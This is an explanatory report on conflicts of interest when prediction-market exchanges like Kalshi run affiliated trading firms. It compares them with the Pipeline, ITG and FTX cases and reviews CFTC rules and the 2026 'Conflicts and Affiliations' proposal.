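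An affiliate with 10,000 No contracts would have received $10,000 if Kalshi had settled at No, nothing if it had settled at Yes and $7,400 at the last price. Settling at the last price also gives an advantage to an affiliate that knows when trading will stop. If it pushed the price of No from 74 to 78 cents with a few late purchases, its original holding would be worth another $400. The public can see the final price and the settlement decision, but not what the affiliate held when the exchange made that decision.

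The accusation that an affiliate's losses drove a settlement comes from outside sports. Kalshi had listed contracts on when Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader. After a US airstrike killed him in February 2026, Kalshi refused to pay Yes holders as winners. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the terms excluded death, which US-regulated exchanges may not offer bets on. Polymarket paid its Yes holders. Jacobs, McKay and Salley (2026) say in *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?* that Kalshi owed the winners $54 million, but the headline of the news story they cite gives that figure as the size of the market.

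Rose blames the refusal on the affiliate's losses but gives no records of its position. The refusal would have saved the affiliate money if it had sold Yes, but denied it winnings if it had bought Yes. No evidence has emerged that the affiliate gained in this case either.

### Policing a sister company

A US exchange has to watch its own market and discipline traders who cheat. In one case, Kalshi's surveillance flagged near-perfect trading in longshot contracts about a YouTube streamer's videos. Kalshi says several users also sent tips, because its trading data are public. The trader was an editor on the show. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) reports a penalty of $20,397.58 ($5,397.58 in surrendered profits and a $15,000 fine) and a two-year suspension. Kalshi's website describes a harsher penalty, with a five-year ban and a tenfold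 financial penalty.

Users can sometimes spot strange trading in anonymous records, and Kalshi will punish a customer for it. But if the exchange fined its affiliate Kalshi Trading $20,000, the money would just move between two companies in the same group. The group would lose money only if it compensated the victims or suspended Kalshi Trading from profitable trading.

The exchange might also have to investigate its own staff. If Kalshi Trading had used information about customers' orders, someone at the exchange would probably have supplied it. Kalshi's definition of insider trading includes trading by anyone with access to material non-public information, so the rule would seem to cover such a case. But the exchange decides whether to open an investigation and how far to take it. The CFTC observes that the exchange's incentive to tolerate a leak aligns with the affiliate's incentive to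 exploit it.

Some commenters told the CFTC that equal-access rules, review by an exchange's regulatory oversight committee and the CFTC's own examinations would be enough. The CFTC answered that all three ultimately depend on the exchange policing itself. This argument is more convincing for the committee than for the examinations, because the CFTC can demand records that the exchange would rather not show. But its examiners would still have to find a few suspicious trades among millions, and the exchange's surveillance staff would be best placed to tell them where to look.

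An operator that also owns the clearinghouse has further influence. The CFTC mentions its discretion over margin (the money traders must deposit), automatic liquidation of their positions and the handling of defaults. This discretion matters little while every contract is fully collateralized, because nobody can owe more than they have already paid in. It would matter more if the CFTC granted the September 2026 request by Kalshi's clearinghouse, Kalshi Klear, to let some large traders deposit less. Kalshi Klear's 2025 rulebook already had a chapter on margin and a rule on risk management actions.

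Suppose an outside firm and the affiliate have each sold 10,000 Yes contracts at 52 cents. Full collateral would require each to deposit $4,800, its largest possible loss, but with margin each might deposit only $1,500. Dallas scores, the price rises to 70 cents, and each is $1,800 behind. The clearinghouse demands more money from the outside firm at once and, when it doesn't arrive, buys back the firm's contracts at 72 cents, leaving it with a $2,000 loss. The clearinghouse gives the affiliate another ten minutes, during which New York scores and the price returns to 52 cents, erasing the affiliate's loss.

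The outside firm would know how quickly the clearinghouse had closed the firm's position, but not that the affiliate had received more time to meet its margin call. A regulator could compare the margin calls sent to both firms. The clearinghouse might have a legitimate reason for the difference, such as the affiliate's larger reserves, so the regulator would need to know whether other firms with similar reserves got the same extra time.

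### What is known about actual misuse

Exchanges have the information and authority to help an affiliate, but it is less certain how easily the information could reach the affiliate. The CFTC says the record indicates that exchanges with affiliates already keep separate systems, staff and premises. But it also asked those exchanges to describe their barriers and to say whether its understanding was correct, so it may have been relying largely on what they had told it. Kalshi's rulebook also makes an exception for shared directors, which leaves a way around the separation.

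An operator's incentive to favour its own trading firm depends on how much the firm earns compared with the exchange. By Kalshi's own upper limit, Kalshi Trading was the maker for at most about 310 million sports contracts in November 2025. An unfair advantage worth 1 cent a contract would have earned it up to $3.1 million that month. Jacobs and colleagues put Kalshi's 2025 revenue at $263.5 million, an average of about $22 million a month. On those figures, if a scandal had driven away more than about a seventh of Kalshi's business, the lost revenue would have exceeded the gain from the unfair advantage.

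That is a substantial deterrent, but only if discovery is likely. It is weaker at a small exchange whose affiliate supplies most of the quotes, because the exchange earns less from fees and has few outside firms to lose. An affiliate employee whose bonus depends on trading profits might also take a risk that would be foolish for the group as a whole.

No publicly known court finding, regulator's order or set of trading records shows that a sports prediction exchange gave its affiliate confidential information or secret advantages, settled a contract to suit it, or shielded it from discipline. The CFTC describes what an exchange could do when it sets out its concerns, but gives no example of one that did it. Regulators have proved misconduct of this kind at trading venues in other markets, which makes the concern reasonable but is not evidence against Kalshi or its rivals.

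The lawsuits against Kalshi come closer to alleging a conflict of interest than a misuse of information. The *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025) alleges that Kalshi or an affiliate buys the other side of customers' bets, which could be true even if the affiliate received no special treatment. Another class action, described by Awful Announcing, alleges that Kalshi's subsidiaries bet against customers whose bets stray from Kalshi's "internal projected odds". Any market maker compares the market's price with its own estimate, but the allegation would be much more serious if the exchange had produced those odds from confidential data and passed them to the affiliate.

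Matt Kalish's claim about user IDs concerns confidential information, but he accuses Kalshi of giving it to market makers generally, which would not give Kalshi Trading an advantage over Susquehanna.

The lack of evidence is more reassuring about some practices than others. If an exchange regularly let its affiliate jump the queue, traders who track their place in the queue would probably have noticed and complained by now. But an affiliate could see Frank's order early, or look at other firms' quotes before answering Grace, for years without either of them being able to tell. To rule that out, an investigator would need the exchange's time-stamped orders and quotes with account names attached, and a log of who at the affiliate could see them.

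## Trading venues found to have exploited or misled their customers

Regulators have shown that several trading venues in other markets misled customers about their in-house trading firms. The best-documented cases are two private venues for trading shares, run by Pipeline and ITG, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### An affiliate behind most of the trades

Pipeline Trading Systems opened its venue in September 2004 for pension funds and other institutions that trade large blocks of shares. These investors try to hide their orders so that nobody can trade ahead of them. Pipeline therefore ran a dark pool, a private venue that reveals little or nothing about its customers' orders. When a customer placed an order, other customers saw only that somebody wanted to trade that stock, not the price, the size, or whether the order was to buy or sell.

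Pipeline advertised "natural" trades, which customers would have understood to mean trades with other investors, not with a dealer or the venue itself. It also told its sales staff to say that it had no in-house trading desk trying to game customers' orders. But it had created its own trading firm a few months before opening. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock trading, found in *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011) that this affiliate was party to 97.5% of the shares traded in the first four months, and to about 80% of all trading up to the end of 2009. Ten months after opening, Pipeline renamed the firm Aurora Technology Partners to obscure the connection.

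The affiliate tried to guess whether a customer was buying or selling, traded in the same direction on other markets, and then filled the customer's order. Suppose a fund orders 25,000 shares when the market price is $20.00. The affiliate guesses that the fund is buying, and buys 25,000 shares elsewhere at an average of $20.02, which moves the price to $20.05. It then sells the shares to the fund at $20.05 and makes $750. The fund pays $1,250 more than it would have at $20.00, and the other $500 goes to the traders who sold to the affiliate.

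The SEC did not call this illegal front-running, in which a broker misuses a particular customer's order. The affiliate based most of its guesses on past trading and small test orders. The SEC also found that prices moved further against customers when the affiliate filled their orders than when customers traded with each other, though other factors may have caused much of the difference.

But Pipeline did help the affiliate guess. It supplied a data feed that made customers' activity easy to track by computer, and refused the same feed to an outside market maker because it feared the market maker would exploit customers. It lowered the minimum order size for some stocks, partly to reduce the affiliate's risk. The affiliate's first manager, who had also designed the venue, could see customers' names and orders, usually after they had traded. Pipeline's help desk once phoned the affiliate's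 head trader with the direction and exact size of a customer's interest. Yet in June 2009, Pipeline's compliance officer assured every customer that affiliates received no preferential treatment and could not see other customers' orders.

Pipeline's affiliate received special treatment but still lost money over its whole life to 2010, after salaries and other expenses. This is a useful comparison for Lopes Lara's statement that Kalshi Trading was "not profitable". The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trades from 2004 to 2006, which Pipeline regarded as a marketing cost. It roughly broke even in 2007 and made $32.2 million over the next three years.

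Pipeline paid a $1 million penalty, and its founder and its chairman paid $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC penalized them for misleading customers, leaving Pipeline's trading affiliate out of regulatory filings and failing to protect confidential data; owning a trading firm was not itself a violation.

Customers reacted more severely. Both executives resigned within a month, according to Institutional Investor's *Pipeline Financial Chairman, CEO Exit* (2011). Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011) reported that Pipeline then barred the affiliate from the venue and decided to sell it, because most clients had said they were uncomfortable trading while it had access. But Pipeline's new chairman also apologized to the clients who had been content to trade with the affiliate.

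Of the three cases, Pipeline's marketing is the most like a sports prediction exchange's, because it too suggested that customers traded with one another. Most of its customer agreements said that unnamed affiliates might trade, but the SEC still found the marketing misleading, because customers could not have known from such a clause that one affiliate was behind four-fifths of the trading. Kalshi is more open, as it names Kalshi Trading in its rulebook. The 6% limit it has given for that firm's share of sports market making is also far below Pipeline's figure, though thinly traded contracts could be an exception.

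The trading method would be harder to copy. Everyone can see the standing offers in Kalshi's order book, so an affiliate gains no advantage from guessing that they exist. The affiliate could still buy Dallas contracts on Polymarket US before selling them to a large buyer on Kalshi, but an order like Ann's trades at once, leaving no time for this. Parlay requests leave a little more time, since a market maker could buy some of the legs before answering.

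### A ban on sharing data that failed

ITG, a stockbroker that ran a dark pool called POSIT, described itself as "agency-only", meaning it traded for customers and never for itself. In April 2010, it secretly started a trading desk, Project Omega. ITG admitted the facts in a settlement with the SEC (2015).

For about eight months, the desk had a live feed of orders from customers that were brokers. Suppose the best bid for a stock was $10.00 and the best offer was $10.02. When the feed showed that a customer wanted to buy, Omega bought shares on a public market at $10.00. ITG's software then sent the customer's order to POSIT, where Omega sold the shares to the customer at $10.02.

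Omega earned the full 2 cents only if the customer's order was set to pay the offer price. At the midpoint, it would have earned 1 cent. A member of the desk therefore checked with colleagues that the customers the desk had chosen had their orders set to pay the full spread. No other POSIT user could choose or identify its counterparties.

Over 15 months, Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, 262 million of them with POSIT's customers, and took in about $2.1 million, or less than a fifth of a cent per share. A customer would have had little chance of noticing that in the price of any one trade.

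ITG had rules against all this. Its compliance department wrote to Omega's manager in April and June 2010 that the desk must not have access to information about customers' orders. But the manager was also in charge of POSIT and the software that handled customers' orders, and he kept those jobs. He misled the compliance department about how Omega traded. ITG found out in December, when its chief executive was preparing a board presentation and sent two executives to ask how the desk worked.

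ITG suspended trading but let Omega resume later that month under the same manager. The desk no longer had the live feeds but could still identify POSIT's customers. ITG dismissed the manager and closed the desk in July 2011. Until then, ITG had told neither its customers nor the SEC that the desk existed.

ITG paid $20.3 million to settle, including an $18 million penalty that was more than eight times what Omega had taken in. The SEC (2015) called the penalty its largest yet against a venue of this kind.

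The ITG case weakens the argument that Kalshi would not risk its fee income for a few million dollars in trading profits. ITG's parent company had revenue of about $560 million in 2014, so Omega's $2.1 million was trivial compared with the business it put at risk. But Omega's manager wanted to show that the project could work, and his superiors did not at first know what he was doing. When they found out, they let him continue with some restrictions.

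Kalshi's Rule 2.12 is stricter than ITG's memos because it also requires separate premises and computer systems, whereas some of Omega's staff moved back and forth between the desk and their old jobs. But the rule makes an exception for shared directors, which leaves a similar weakness. Omega shows what one person with both roles can do despite a written rule against it.

ITG also knew more about its customers' plans than an exchange normally does. As a broker, it might receive an order for 1,000 shares and send it to the market in ten pieces, so Omega could see how much more the customer planned to buy. If Ann breaks up a large purchase of Dallas contracts herself, Kalshi sees only the orders she has already sent. A request for a quote on a parlay is closer to ITG's case, since it reveals the whole bet before the customer trades.

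Confidential data can also help an employee who trades on a competitor's platform, a problem daily fantasy sports companies faced in 2015. In their contests, entrants pick a line-up of real players and win prizes if those players do well. The largest prizes go to a few entrants out of thousands, so it helps to know which players most others have picked and to choose good players they have overlooked.

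In September 2015, a DraftKings employee with access to figures on how often entrants had picked each player won $350,000 in a football contest at FanDuel, its main rival. He had also published DraftKings' figures for that week's games before all its line-ups were final. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm hired by DraftKings to investigate, concluded that he had received the figures 40 minutes after FanDuel's deadline for changing line-ups and so could not have used them to win.

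Both companies already barred employees from their own contests, and after the outcry they also barred them from playing for money on other sites. New York's attorney general also investigated the industry, and in 2016 each company agreed to pay $6 million to settle claims of misleading advertising. The settlement did not concern the employee's prize.

Cheating has not been proven in this episode, though DraftKings chose and paid the investigators who cleared its employee. The episode still matters for prediction markets because several exchanges list the same games. An employee who sees a well-informed customer buying contracts on Dallas at one exchange could buy them at another, where the first exchange's surveillance staff would not see the trade. A ban on sharing data with an affiliate would not prevent this, so exchanges also need to restrict their staff's trading on other exchanges.

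### Privileges written into the software

FTX opened to the public in 2019 and became the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its majority owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that made markets on FTX from the start. The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) quotes an August 2022 interview in which Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, said there was "a Chinese wall in terms of information sharing" between the two. She also denied that Alameda got special treatment.

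FTX's software exempted Alameda from rules that applied to ordinary customers. Many customers traded with borrowed money, and FTX automatically closed their positions if their losses grew too large, but it did not do this to Alameda. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), a setting labelled "Allow Negative" also let Alameda withdraw assets when its account was already below zero, and its borrowing limit was $65 billion. When FTX opened, it had no bank accounts for customers' deposits, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled.

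The CFTC also alleged that Alameda's orders reached FTX several milliseconds faster than those of comparable customers and skipped a check that the account held enough money. The court did not include this claim in its findings of fact, so it is less firmly established than the borrowing privileges.

Alameda spent FTX customers' deposits on its own trading and on investments that it could not sell quickly. When cryptocurrency prices fell in the spring of 2022, its lenders demanded repayment, and Alameda took billions more from FTX to pay them. By mid-2022 it owed FTX about $8 billion. FTX executives hid the debt by moving it to an account that Bankman-Fried later called "the weird Korean account".

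The news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers began to withdraw their money, and within a week FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

A jury convicted FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge found that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). An appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order in June 2026 (ABI, 2026, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*). In the CFTC's case, FTX and Alameda agreed to pay $8.7 billion in restitution and give up $4 billion in gains, mainly through the bankruptcy.

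FTX customers' $8 billion went missing because Alameda, the exchange's own trading firm, took their deposits, not because they lost it in trades against Alameda. On a prediction exchange, the equivalent would be a clearinghouse that let the affiliate sell Ann her 100 contracts without paying in its $48. If Dallas won, the clearinghouse would have only Ann's own $52 to cover the $100 it owed her.

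Full collateral prevents this, as long as the clearinghouse enforces it as strictly for the affiliate as for everyone else. Alameda's exemption from forced sales would be a closer parallel if Kalshi's clearinghouse let large traders post less than full collateral.

### Who was checking

The table compares the three venues with Kalshi.

| Venue | What it told customers about in-house trading | Customer data available to its traders | Special terms for its traders | Who was checking |
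|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Unnamed affiliates might trade, but with no advantage | Names and orders, mostly after the trade | Better data feed and a say in minimum order sizes | Pipeline, using a price measure it had chosen |
| ITG | It did not trade for itself | Live orders and customers' identities | Choice of which customers to trade with | A compliance department that the desk's manager misled |
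| FTX | Alameda was separate and got no special treatment | Senior staff of both companies had wide access to each other's systems, the CFTC alleged | Almost unlimited borrowing and no forced sales | No CFTC supervision, as FTX.com never registered |
| Kalshi | Its rulebook names the affiliate, which it says trades like everyone else | Forbidden, though the exchange may inform shared directors | Can stop quoting at any time; no secret terms known | Its own surveillance staff and the CFTC |

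Pipeline checked whether its customers got fair prices, but its method could miss the harm done to them. It compared the price a customer received with the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after. In the earlier example, suppose the affiliate pushed the stock from $20.00 to $20.05 15 minutes before it filled the fund's order, and the price then stayed there. Pipeline's check would show that the fund got exactly the market price, even though it paid 5 cents a share more than the market price when it placed its order. Unlike other customers, the affiliate knew which measure Pipeline used.

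Pipeline also used this measure to decide which customers to discipline. Its founder told sales staff in 2008 that it suspended a user about twice a year, but Pipeline never suspended or restricted its affiliate. A prediction exchange that published its affiliate's average prices might miss the same problem. A more useful check would compare the price when a user's order or request arrived with the price the user got, both for trades with the affiliate and for trades with everyone else.

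Government registration seems to have protected customers' money better than their information. FTX.com had never registered with the CFTC, but its American sister company, FTX US Derivatives, was a CFTC-registered exchange and clearinghouse, and the CFTC believed it had kept customers' assets properly separate. Pipeline and ITG were registered with the SEC as brokers and had to file descriptions of how their dark pools worked, but both left out their trading firms. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a regulator can check more easily whether money is in an account than whether somebody has looked at an order.

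CFTC-designated exchanges face closer supervision than dark pools, which can operate without registering as stock exchanges. These cases also cannot be used to estimate how common such misconduct is, because they include only venues that were caught and leave out those that ran an affiliate fairly.

Nadex, a CFTC-regulated exchange for binary options (contracts that pay a fixed sum or nothing), may be one of the latter. The British trading company IG Group owned it for more than a decade, and another IG subsidiary, Market Risk Management, made markets there. IG disclosed both companies' roles in its annual reports, so the arrangement was far more open than Pipeline's or ITG's. Crypto.com later bought Nadex, and Robinhood now sends some of its customers' orders there. Of the four venues, Nadex had the products most like sports contracts. IG's annual reports don't show whether its affiliate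 saw other traders' orders or received better terms. Nadex's history is therefore evidence that an exchange can disclose an affiliate and stay in business for years, but only weak evidence that the affiliate treated users fairly.

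## What federal law already requires of an exchange

Current CFTC rules generally allow a US derivatives exchange to share an owner with a firm that trades on it, as long as the companies meet the requirements on conflicts of interest and fair access, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Those requirements forbid many of the favours an exchange could do for that firm. But Congress and the CFTC wrote them for exchanges in general, and none deals specifically with an exchange whose sister company trades on it.

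### The core principles

An exchange's broadest duties are the core principles in the Commodity Exchange Act, which it must meet to keep its designation. The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), the notice that contains the July 2026 proposal, relies mainly on four of them.

| Core principle | What the exchange must do | How it applies to a trading affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Enforce its own rules, including those on access | It must investigate and punish the affiliate like any other member |
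| 9 | Provide a competitive, open and efficient market | It should not secretly move the affiliate's orders up the queue |
| 12 | Protect traders from abuse and promote fair trading | It must not let the affiliate buy ahead of Frank's large order |
| 16 | Minimize conflicts of interest in its decisions and have a process for resolving them | It needs a fair way to settle a disputed contract that the affiliate holds |

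Principle 16 comes closest to addressing the problem, but it concerns the exchange's decisions. If Kalshi Trading sells Ann 100 contracts at the market price, the exchange has made no decision in its affiliate's favour, even though the group gains if she loses.

The statute also gives each exchange "reasonable discretion" over how it complies, unless the CFTC determines otherwise by rule. If a dispute like the one over Cardi B's halftime show arose at an exchange whose affiliate held 10,000 No contracts, the exchange could leave the decision to independent directors or to a compliance officer who doesn't know what the affiliate holds. Either arrangement could satisfy principle 16.

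### Guidance on directors and committees

The CFTC publishes "acceptable practices" for principle 16. An exchange can follow them to show that it complies, but it may choose another method, so they have not been binding.

Under these practices, at least 35% of an exchange's directors should be "public", meaning they have no relationship with the exchange that could affect their judgment. A board of seven would need three. Officers and employees of the exchange or its affiliates don't qualify, and neither does anyone who receives more than $100,000 a year from them for legal, accounting or consulting work. The same tests apply to a director's immediate family, and they cover the past year.

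A public director may also sit on the board of an affiliate, such as the exchange's parent company, but the practices exclude directors of the exchange's members. Kalshi Trading is a member of Kalshi, so a director of Kalshi Trading would not count as a public director of Kalshi.

A regulatory oversight committee, made up only of public directors, should supervise the exchange's chief regulatory officer, review the budget, pay and staffing of the exchange's compliance department, and report every year to the board and the CFTC. No one group of industry participants should dominate a disciplinary panel, and the practices suggest including at least one person who would qualify as a public director.

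Such oversight can work only if information reaches the directors. For months, even ITG's chief executive did not know how Project Omega traded.

The CFTC believes that most, if not all, exchanges already follow these practices, and it now proposes to make them binding. *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes this as one of the less controversial parts of the proposal. The requirement would change little at an exchange that already complies, except that the exchange could no longer choose to drop the practices.

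### Equal access and comparable fees

CFTC regulation 38.151 already limits an exchange's discretion over access and fees. The current text, in the eCFR's *Compliance With Rules*, requires an exchange to give impartial access to its markets and services, using transparent criteria that it applies without discrimination. The exchange must also charge comparable fees to members who receive equal access or services. An exchange that processed its affiliate's cancellations first, or gave it a private rebate of $2,500 on a million contracts, would almost certainly break this rule.

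The exchange can still charge a market maker less than it charges Ann if the firm takes on duties that she doesn't. The CFTC treats such incentive programs as exchange rules, so an exchange must file them with the agency. Staff expect each filing to state who can join the program, which products it covers, what participants must do, what they receive and how long it lasts. An exchange that gave its affiliate a secret rebate would therefore also break the filing requirement.

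Even when the affiliate trades on equal terms, its group has an advantage because the fees the affiliate pays stay within the group. Impartial access also doesn't require the affiliate to yield to traders who later offer the same price.

The regulation protects members, other people with trading privileges, and software vendors, but doesn't mention a broker's customers. It may therefore not protect a Robinhood user who cannot earn Kalshi's rewards for standing orders.

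In November 2026, the CFTC applied the regulation to a different problem, giving exchanges 30 days to stop restricting access by US state or explain why they could not. According to *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight* (Halvorsen, 2026), exchanges must also make sure that the brokers they work with don't impede access. The CFTC had sued Utah eight days earlier over its ban on prediction markets. *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing* (Tupikova, 2026) notes that the CFTC's interpretation doesn't mention state courts.

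This dispute has little to do with trading affiliates, but it shows how broadly the CFTC can interpret "impartial access" without adopting a new rule. For affiliates, the agency has chosen to propose a rule, which takes longer.

### Trading abuses and surveillance

Every exchange must prohibit front-running, so an affiliate that used advance knowledge of Frank's order to buy 2,000 contracts ahead of him would break the exchange's rules. Exchanges that let brokers bring in orders must also prohibit "trading against customer orders".

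The regulation lists that phrase among abuses of customers by intermediaries. It is aimed at a broker that handles a customer's order and improperly takes the other side, not at affiliate market making in general. Kalshi Trading doesn't handle Ann's order when it sells to her through the order book, so the ban does not seem to apply. The ban could matter more where one corporate group owns both the broker and the trading firm, as Flutter would if it quoted prices to FanDuel Predicts customers.

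Federal rules require an exchange's automated surveillance system to process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day. The system must also be able to calculate traders' gains and losses and reconstruct the sequence of events. An exchange should therefore already have the records needed to check whether its affiliate regularly buys just before large customers do.

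Compliance staff must open an investigation if the CFTC asks for one or they have a reasonable basis to suspect a violation. They normally have 12 months to finish it, and must write a report whether or not they find a violation. An exchange may send the same firm only one warning letter in 12 months for the same violation. These rules make it harder for an exchange to drop a case against its affiliate without leaving a record, but the exchange's own staff still judge whether there is enough evidence to open an investigation.

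An exchange may hire an outside regulatory service provider to watch its market, but under the eCFR text, the exchange must keep the final decision on disciplinary charges and on cancelling trades. If it rejects the provider's recommendation, it must record why. The provider could uncover misconduct by the affiliate, but the exchange would still decide whether to bring charges.

An exchange could also favour its affiliate by cancelling trades. Suppose the affiliate means to offer 1,000 Yes contracts at 52 cents but types 25 by mistake, and Carla buys them all. The affiliate receives $270 less than it intended, and cancelling the trade would spare it that loss. An exchange may cancel trades to limit a market disruption caused by such an error, but its standards for doing so must be clear, fair and public. It could not properly cancel the affiliate's trade if it would have held Ben to the same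 mistake.

### Employees and confidential information

CFTC regulation 1.59(d) bars an exchange's staff from trading on material non-public information "obtained through special access related to the performance of such ...", or passing it to others, as King & Spalding's *New Trick, Same Crime?* (2026) explains. A Kalshi employee who told Kalshi Trading about Frank's order would break this rule even if the employee made no trade.

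The quoted wording depends on how the employee got the information, not where he trades. It therefore seems to cover an employee who sees a well-informed customer buying Dallas contracts on Kalshi and then buys them on Polymarket US, which is the gap that the 2015 fantasy sports episode exposed.

Exchanges also have their own restrictions. Kalshi's rulebook, for example, bans trading by directors and employees who have non-public information. The CFTC's guidance on principle 16 calls for limits on information that someone gains through an ownership interest in an exchange. This matters when a holding company owns both an exchange and a trading firm, because confidential information could pass between them through their common owner.

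Rule 180.1, the CFTC's general anti-fraud rule, applies to traders as well as exchange staff. It is modelled on the rule the SEC uses against insider trading in shares. In a February 2026 advisory, the CFTC's enforcement division said the rule covers people who misuse confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The division gave two of Kalshi's disciplinary cases as examples, one involving the YouTube editor and the other a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy.

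According to King & Spalding, an employee who uses information learned at work to bet can violate the rule by defrauding his employer. That reasoning fits a rogue employee at an exchange, but it is harder to apply if the exchange's managers deliberately give customers' data to the affiliate, because then nobody has deceived the exchange.

The CFTC would probably have to show that the group had deceived its customers or broken a duty to them. Kalshi's published rule says that its affiliate has no access to confidential trading information, which could help prove deception if the affiliate did have access. An exchange that had promised less might be harder to pursue under rule 180.1, though it could still be violating core principles 12 and 16.

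### Safeguards that exchanges chose themselves

Some exchanges have gone further than the general rules require. The CFTC found that some exchanges with affiliated market makers had disclosed the relationship, while others had barred the affiliate from non-public information or changed the usual order of the queue. According to the notice, about eight of the 27 exchanges the CFTC has designated have affiliated market makers, so the figure of eight mentioned earlier counts exchanges, not trading firms.

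Each measure deals with a different part of the conflict. With disclosure, Ann knows that she may be trading with the operator's group, but she doesn't get a better price. An information barrier protects her only if it works, and she can't check whether it does. Giving the affiliate lower priority helps Ben, who would get Ann's order even if the affiliate had offered the same price first. It doesn't help Ann if the affiliate is the only seller.

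The CFTC said these measures had helped make the markets fairer and more trusted, but called them "uneven". Exchanges had adopted them to different degrees and recorded them in different kinds of documents. An exchange could weaken or abandon its measures, and the CFTC could not examine or enforce all of them in the same way. Traders on several exchanges could not count on the same protection at each.

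Core principle 2 requires an exchange to enforce its own rules, so Kalshi must apply Rule 2.12 to Kalshi Trading for as long as the rule stands. A statement on a help page is easier to change than a rule, and Kalshi's page on who users trade with no longer mentions Kalshi Trading.

### The 2023 request and the 2025 withdrawal

CFTC staff addressed this conflict at Kalshi in 2021 by telling the exchange to amend its rules before its affiliate could trade. On 27 June 2023, staff from three CFTC divisions asked the public about affiliations more broadly, including those between exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and trading firms. They asked partly because more companies wanted to combine these businesses. Most of those who commented on exchanges' links with market participants preferred general principles to detailed rules.

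In March 2024, the commission proposed rules meant to keep exchanges' policing of their markets independent. The rules would have set minimum fitness standards and governance requirements, and required exchanges to identify, manage and resolve conflicts of interest.

The CFTC withdrew its proposed governance rules in September 2025. Its withdrawal notice, *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities Regarding Governance* (2025), gives two reasons. The CFTC wanted to reconsider how the rules would work as the industry and its market structures changed, and it said many exchanges belonged to larger corporate groups that already had their own governance standards and conflict-of-interest requirements. Acting Chairman Caroline Pham cast the only recorded vote.

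FIA's *CFTC withdraws “duplicative and unnecessary” proposed rulemakings* (2025) linked that month's withdrawals to the Trump administration's aim of simplifying regulation. The CFTC's second reason is weak for an exchange with a trading affiliate, because the parent company that sets the group's standards may also receive the affiliate's profits.

The withdrawal notice left room for a new proposal, and the CFTC issued one ten months later under a new chairman, Michael Selig. He also favours light regulation, and had said in April 2026 that regulators should administer "the minimum effective dose". The CFTC had cited companies' own standards as a reason to drop the rules in its 2025 notice, but in the 2026 notice it found that voluntary measures had not given traders consistent protection.

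## The CFTC's 2026 proposal on exchanges' own trading firms

The CFTC approved its proposal, *Conflicts and Affiliations*, on 30 July 2026 and published it on 6 August. Under it, an exchange's affiliate could trade on that exchange for its own account only as a market maker, and the exchange would have to fill everyone else's orders at the same price first. The exchange would also need procedures for dealing with any affiliate that trades there or brings in customers.

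The CFTC thinks separation and disclosure are enough for an affiliated broker. But those measures don't stop the exchange's corporate group from gaining when an affiliated trading firm wins money from a user like Ann, so the agency also proposes to restrict how such a firm trades.

### Procedures for all affiliates

The CFTC counts a company as an exchange's affiliate if one controls the other or if somebody else controls both. Control is the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or any other means. The agency preferred this test to a fixed ownership percentage, so it is unclear whether Susquehanna's 45% stake in Rothera makes it an affiliate. If the stake doesn't amount to control, Susquehanna could keep its place in Rothera's queue and take any position it liked. The CFTC asks whether the definition should also cover part-owners without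 control.

An exchange's procedures would have to cover computer systems, staff, offices, records and disclosure. The accompanying guidance recommends that the exchange keep its trading, surveillance and record-keeping systems separate from those of its affiliated trading firm. The exchange could give the affiliate non-public information only if all traders received it, or if it concerned only the affiliate and its customers. Kalshi's Rule 2.12 also lets the exchange give such information to directors it shares with Kalshi Trading, an exception the guidance does not include.

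The two companies could share accountants, payroll staff and some technicians, but the CFTC's provisional view is that they could not share lawyers or compliance officers. These limits would rule out an arrangement like the one at ITG, where one manager ran both the dark pool and the trading desk. It is less clear whether a shared director would count as shared staff.

The proposal appears to contain two drafting errors. In its explanation, the CFTC applies the procedures to every affiliate, but the five detailed requirements for exchanges name only futures commission merchants, a type of broker. Read literally, they would require Kalshi to withhold non-public information from its broker, Kinetic, but not from Kalshi Trading. The general duty to have procedures does cover trading firms, as does the guidance, though the latter isn't binding. The definition of "affiliate market participant"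 for exchanges also omits the control test, so Ann would qualify simply by trading. The CFTC can correct both errors in a final rule.

Clearinghouses would need similar procedures for affiliates that clear trades with them, and would have to record each conflict and how they resolved it. In an earlier example, a clearinghouse gave its affiliate ten extra minutes to meet a margin call. Under the proposal, the clearinghouse should at least have a written explanation for that decision, though it would not have to give every firm the same amount of time.

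### A ban with one exception

The proposal bans affiliate trading indirectly, by setting conditions that an exchange must meet at all times if it lets an affiliate trade for its own account. The CFTC intends for the affiliate to stop trading if the exchange fails any of them. The agency wants a permanent exception for market makers because prediction markets constantly list small, short-lived contracts that outside firms may not bother to quote.

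The conditions would apply to everything the affiliate trades on the exchange. An affiliate that made markets only in football would still have to meet them when it bet on elections, from any account. The CFTC asks whether some of the conditions should instead apply only to the affiliate's market making.

The proposed definition of a trading affiliate covers only "a member" of the exchange, so an affiliate that traded through a broker might claim that it isn't covered. But the CFTC says it wants substance to matter more than form and to cover any affiliate that trades for its own account.

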